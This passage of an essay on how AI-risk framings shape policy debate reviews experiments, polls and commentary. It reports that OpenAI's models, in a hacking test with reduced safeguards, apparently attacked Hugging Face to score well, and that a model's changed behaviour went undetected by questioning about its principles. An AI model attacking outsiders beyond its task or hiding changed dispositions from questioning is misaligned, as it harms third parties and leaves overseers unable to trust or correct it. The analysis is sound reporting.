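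The setting is artificial, and most of the results come from a single run, but the effect is too large to dismiss easily. It suggests that neither frightening nor admirable fiction is likely to set a model's behaviour permanently. The model that now mostly chose the cheaper crew still endorsed the charter in ordinary conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

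## How the framing changes debates about AI risk

Critics say that talk of superhuman machines draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, persuades people that they can do nothing, and lets companies blame their machines. Some people who take the danger seriously argue instead that calling it a myth helps companies that oppose regulation. These are all claims about cause and effect, so people can test them without knowing whether the singularity is coming.

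### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. O'Sullivan makes the same complaint, saying that while people debate whether a future machine might wipe out humanity, they aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates.

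In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

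The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing. Capability is rated from 1 to 5, and the other two from 1 to 10.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 3,000 | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

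If the extinction headlines had distracted people, the numbers in the table would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. It also did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The rise of 0.18 was the only change in the table that was significant after that correction. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five, but people still thought present harms were more likely.

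The paper's title goes slightly further than these results, which show no consistent distraction but can't rule out a small one. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

The experiments also can't show how the framing affects legislators and funders. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject, and a foundation has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Participants also read a handful of headlines once, which is very different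 from seeing years of news coverage.

O'Sullivan offers some evidence about governments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, to work on extreme risks. These steps show that governments took future systems seriously, but not that they would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers. American states also kept legislating. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts 700 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2024, dozens of which passed. A better test would compare budgets, hearings and enforcement before and after 2023, when extinction became a prominent subject, in countries that took it up and countries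 that didn't.

### Inevitability and resignation

O'Sullivan also argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built". The evidence for this is thin and mostly indirect. In 2012 the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. People who read that the limits would definitely come into force liked them more than a comparison group did, while those who read that the plan had a small chance of failing liked them less. Certainty alone seems to have made people more accepting. But a speed limit is a minor nuisance, and people might react differently to a technology they thought could kill them.

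Polls suggest that any resignation has limits. In a Gallup poll reported by HumanXAI (2026), 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, and 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In the British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, many people felt they had no influence over AI. People can feel powerless and still want rules, so a belief in inevitability may reduce their willingness to campaign for regulation more than it reduces their support for it.

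Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained campaigning. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to their own lives. A belief that AI is unstoppable is not among these explanations. They report that messages mentioning jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern, and that a test with 1,063 respondents supported this. The researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations with an interest in finding messages that mobilise people, and people who express concern in a survey may not act on it.

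Resignation is easier to find among people who write about policy. The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, in November 2026 that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen, and people can probably do little to affect the outcome. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2032 to 2037. He suggested, half joking, that people could spend the extra years with their loved ones and try some new restaurants.

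A five-year delay would matter much more if researchers could use the time to learn to control superhuman AI. Suppose that takes ten years of work and the intelligence explosion is five years away. Halving the pace of AI progress would then give them just enough time. Smith doubts they could succeed, because he expects an exploding AI to outgrow their work and set its own goals. His reason for pessimism about the research would apply even if governments could choose when the explosion happens.

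### Rogue machines and responsible companies

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, headlines used the word "rogue", including the Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel summed up the message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

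In KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the social scientist Hannes Cools says that switching off safeguards was "a human decision" and that the system followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, says in the same report that the system carried out the attack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". They are mostly answering different questions, and Cools can be right about who was responsible even if Shea-Blymyer is right about how independently the models acted. OpenAI's staff chose to run a hacking test with reduced safeguards, but by the company's account, nobody told the models to attack a real business.

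People often hold an owner or maker responsible for something that acts without orders. The owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the damage it does, even though nobody told it to attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar comparison in The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). If a chemical had eaten through its container and spilt into a neighbourhood, he said, "we would not marvel at the engineering of the new chemical". So people can fear powerful AI and still hold the company that built it responsible.

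Two other critics thought OpenAI's account of the incident was self-serving. In a LinkedIn post that The National quotes, Timnit Gebru complained that the company had downplayed what it did by calling its dealings with Hugging Face a "partnership". John Thickstun of Cornell University thought it had exaggerated what its technology could do. He says in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI has warned about dangerous models since 2019 partly to suggest that they are powerful and deserve investment. Both criticisms could be true.

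Officials have shown little sign of shifting blame from the companies to the machines. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, according to Straight Arrow.

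But Nguyen and colleagues worry that officials may spend their investigations on why a model misbehaved and neglect what managers knew and which risks they accepted. The effect could also depend on the type of case. In a negligence suit, a company that has warned for years about machines escaping control could hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable. American computer-crime law, however, punishes people who intentionally break into systems, so blaming the model might be a useful defence.

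Some experimental evidence suggests that wording affects blame. In 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied reactions to an AI-generated portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,000. People assigned credit and responsibility differently depending on whether the program was described as a tool or as an agent. A similar experiment using an account of the July attack could test whether the word "rogue" makes people blame the company less or only makes them more afraid of AI.

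### Scepticism as a political tool

By the autumn, less alarming accounts of the incident were circulating. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, complained that observers had uncritically accepted the industry's story about the power of its agents. On the conservative site Townhall, *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) also blamed people. The writer objects that Congress and the press used the episode to call for wider government authority and treated AI as an "autonomous, apocalyptic force", a political conclusion that many of OpenAI's other critics would reject. Nguyen and colleagues also blame human decisions, but they do so because they want closer scrutiny of the company.

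Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, had warned in 2018 that people might use scepticism about superintelligence in this way. He called scepticism politicised when people express it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to hold off regulation. Doubt was enough for this purpose, so the industry did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe.

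Baum gave several reasons to expect politicised scepticism to work well for AI. The people who know most about the technology often work for the companies that rules would restrict. Some of those companies also control what the public reads, through search engines and social networks. No experiment can settle the argument, since the machine in question doesn't exist and testing it might cause the disaster. Baum found only hints of such scepticism at the time. He also noted that companies could instead express concern to look responsible, as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

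Mark Zuckerberg, one of Baum's examples, was sceptical in 2018 about the dangers of superintelligence. By 2025 he was spending enormous sums to build it, and in 2026 he still suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary. His interest in avoiding restrictions could explain both positions, or he may have changed his mind about the technology. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who calls the singularity "made up", sells the chips that a halt would restrict. But neither side's motives prove it wrong, and Baum himself said that the sceptics might turn out to be correct. His argument is most useful as a warning about the burden of proof, because a government that waits for certainty about superintelligence is choosing to let companies build it in the meantime.

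### Resilience, a halt and what lies between

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the same sense as electricity. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, with people and institutions in control. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread at a similar pace through work where mistakes have serious consequences, however quickly the models improve.

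They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way of distinguishing marketing from fraud, so they would put more effort into mail filters and secure browsers than into teaching models to refuse. They oppose nonproliferation, their word for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or bans on models that anyone can download. They think the knowledge has already spread too far, and that a market with only a few permitted suppliers would leave everyone exposed to the same flaws.

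In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with encryption. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because it might help criminals, but it later gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI has nothing like enriched uranium, though advanced chips are at least a partial equivalent for now. The comparison with encryption helps only if AI turns out to be about as dangerous as encryption, which the two sides dispute.

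Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international halt, would find resilience almost useless, because a society can recover from a cyberattack or even a pandemic but not from extinction, and better defences would make little difference against a machine that could outthink the defenders. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, however, a halt would guard against something that was never going to happen, while delaying the benefits of AI and giving a few governments sweeping power over computing.

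The July incident was an early test of one argument for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a system that takes orders too literally will fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with major ones. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and tries to steal them, so its makers shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's models did something similar when they attacked another company to do well on a test, and OpenAI contained them and tightened its controls. But the models had already harmed an outsider, so the early failures that the argument relies on can be serious.

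Some of the best-known arguments that AI threatens human survival assume an intelligence explosion. If Thorstad's objections to explosive growth are sound, those arguments lose much of their support, and so does the case for putting that scenario ahead of other problems. Because his conclusion is about priorities, he could still accept strict rules against misuse or against systems that become dangerous gradually.

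Some proposals make sense whichever view is right. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the forecasters behind AI 2027. At a two-day workshop that July, participants had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The table compares several policies under the two views.

| Policy | If AI stays a normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
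|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Exposes faulty products and misuse | Gives warning of secret progress or loss of control |
| Technical experts in government | Better rules for everyday AI | Faster response to danger |
| Keeping current AI out of control of critical systems | Prevents accidents | Limits what an untrustworthy system can do |
| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | Reduces harm from attacks | Helps only against weaker systems |
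| Releasing models for anyone to download | Spreads defensive tools and competition | Puts dangerous systems beyond recall |
| An international halt | Large costs for little safety | Possibly the only protection |

The first three policies make sense under both framings, and the fourth mostly does. Both groups also agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend, and that an intelligence explosion inside one secretive company would be dangerous. This agreement would not satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because an audit can reveal a superintelligence without stopping it. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their reply to Thompson that even proposals both groups support, such as auditing, had led to no concrete federal measures.

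Other writers have also looked for common ground. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* picks out twenty policies for Europe that do well in all five of its scenarios, which include market consolidation, an arms race and international cooperation. The method is sensible, but it will always reject a policy that, like fire insurance, is vital in one future and expensive in the others. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, reaches some of their conclusions from the opposite premise. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. This argument supports resilience, but it also supports rivalry that would make a halt harder to agree on.

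### "Super intelligence" in official language

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

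The word "superintelligence", once used mostly by philosophers and futurists, now appears in the titles of government bodies, but the accord contains ordinary tools of company regulation, such as auditors and board committees. Narayanan and Kapoor could support these without believing in superintelligence. Nvidia signed too, although its chief executive dismisses the singularity. Using the word doesn't commit a politician to the policies of people who fear superintelligence, as Trump showed by using it while refusing to slow development.

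The United States and China use different names for the talks they agreed to hold in September. Axios reported that Washington calls them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides accepted the term. China's statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the other phrase. The name could affect what the talks cover, since talks on AI could easily include chip exports, jobs and military drones, while talks on superintelligence suggest a narrower concern with machines that nobody can control.

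Rival powers might find it easier to agree on the narrower subject of catastrophic AI risks. In July, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) described the major powers as beginning to agree about these dangers, despite their rivalry over semiconductors. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people need some stability between competing powers before they can build a society that lives safely with AI. The agendas of the US-China talks will be better evidence of what the two governments fear than the names of the talks.

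### Dangers that need no explosion

Smith's more important argument in November was that the debate about an intelligence explosion may not matter much. AI has improved greatly at mathematics over the past three years, and nobody counts even that as an explosion. He expects machines to surpass people in most fields within fairly few years at the present steady pace. He doesn't find it obvious that an explosion would be more dangerous than this steady progress, or that people living through it could tell the difference.

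He also thinks that steady progress can have sudden effects. A firm usually adopts a technology once it becomes good enough to be worth the cost, so productivity in that line of work rises quickly and then levels off. Noahpinion cites studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines that found this pattern. Suppose an AI system gets 32 per cent of insurance claims wrong and halves its error rate every year. The rate will be 8 per cent after two years and 4 per cent after three. If insurers need a rate below 5 per cent, none will use the system after two years, but all of them might after three. Claims handlers would experience a sudden change even though the system had improved at a steady rate.

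Narayanan and Kapoor would object that most organisations take much longer than this to change. But even the slower future they expect includes serious dangers, such as mass surveillance, heavy job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality and support for authoritarian rule. These arise when people use AI for their own ends, which doesn't require superhuman systems. Criminals who use AI to help them attack hospitals or try to make biological weapons don't need superhuman systems either. The attack on Hugging Face showed that a system far from superintelligent can also cause harm that nobody asked for.

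An intelligence explosion matters most for the fear that one company or machine will gain overwhelming power before anyone else can respond. Even Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not strictly depend on one. They think nobody could control a superintelligence, and their reasoning would apply equally to one that arrived after twenty years of steady work. Slower progress would give people more warnings and more time to act on them. Smith thinks pacing AI might work if progress is steady, because research on controlling it would have a chance to keep up.
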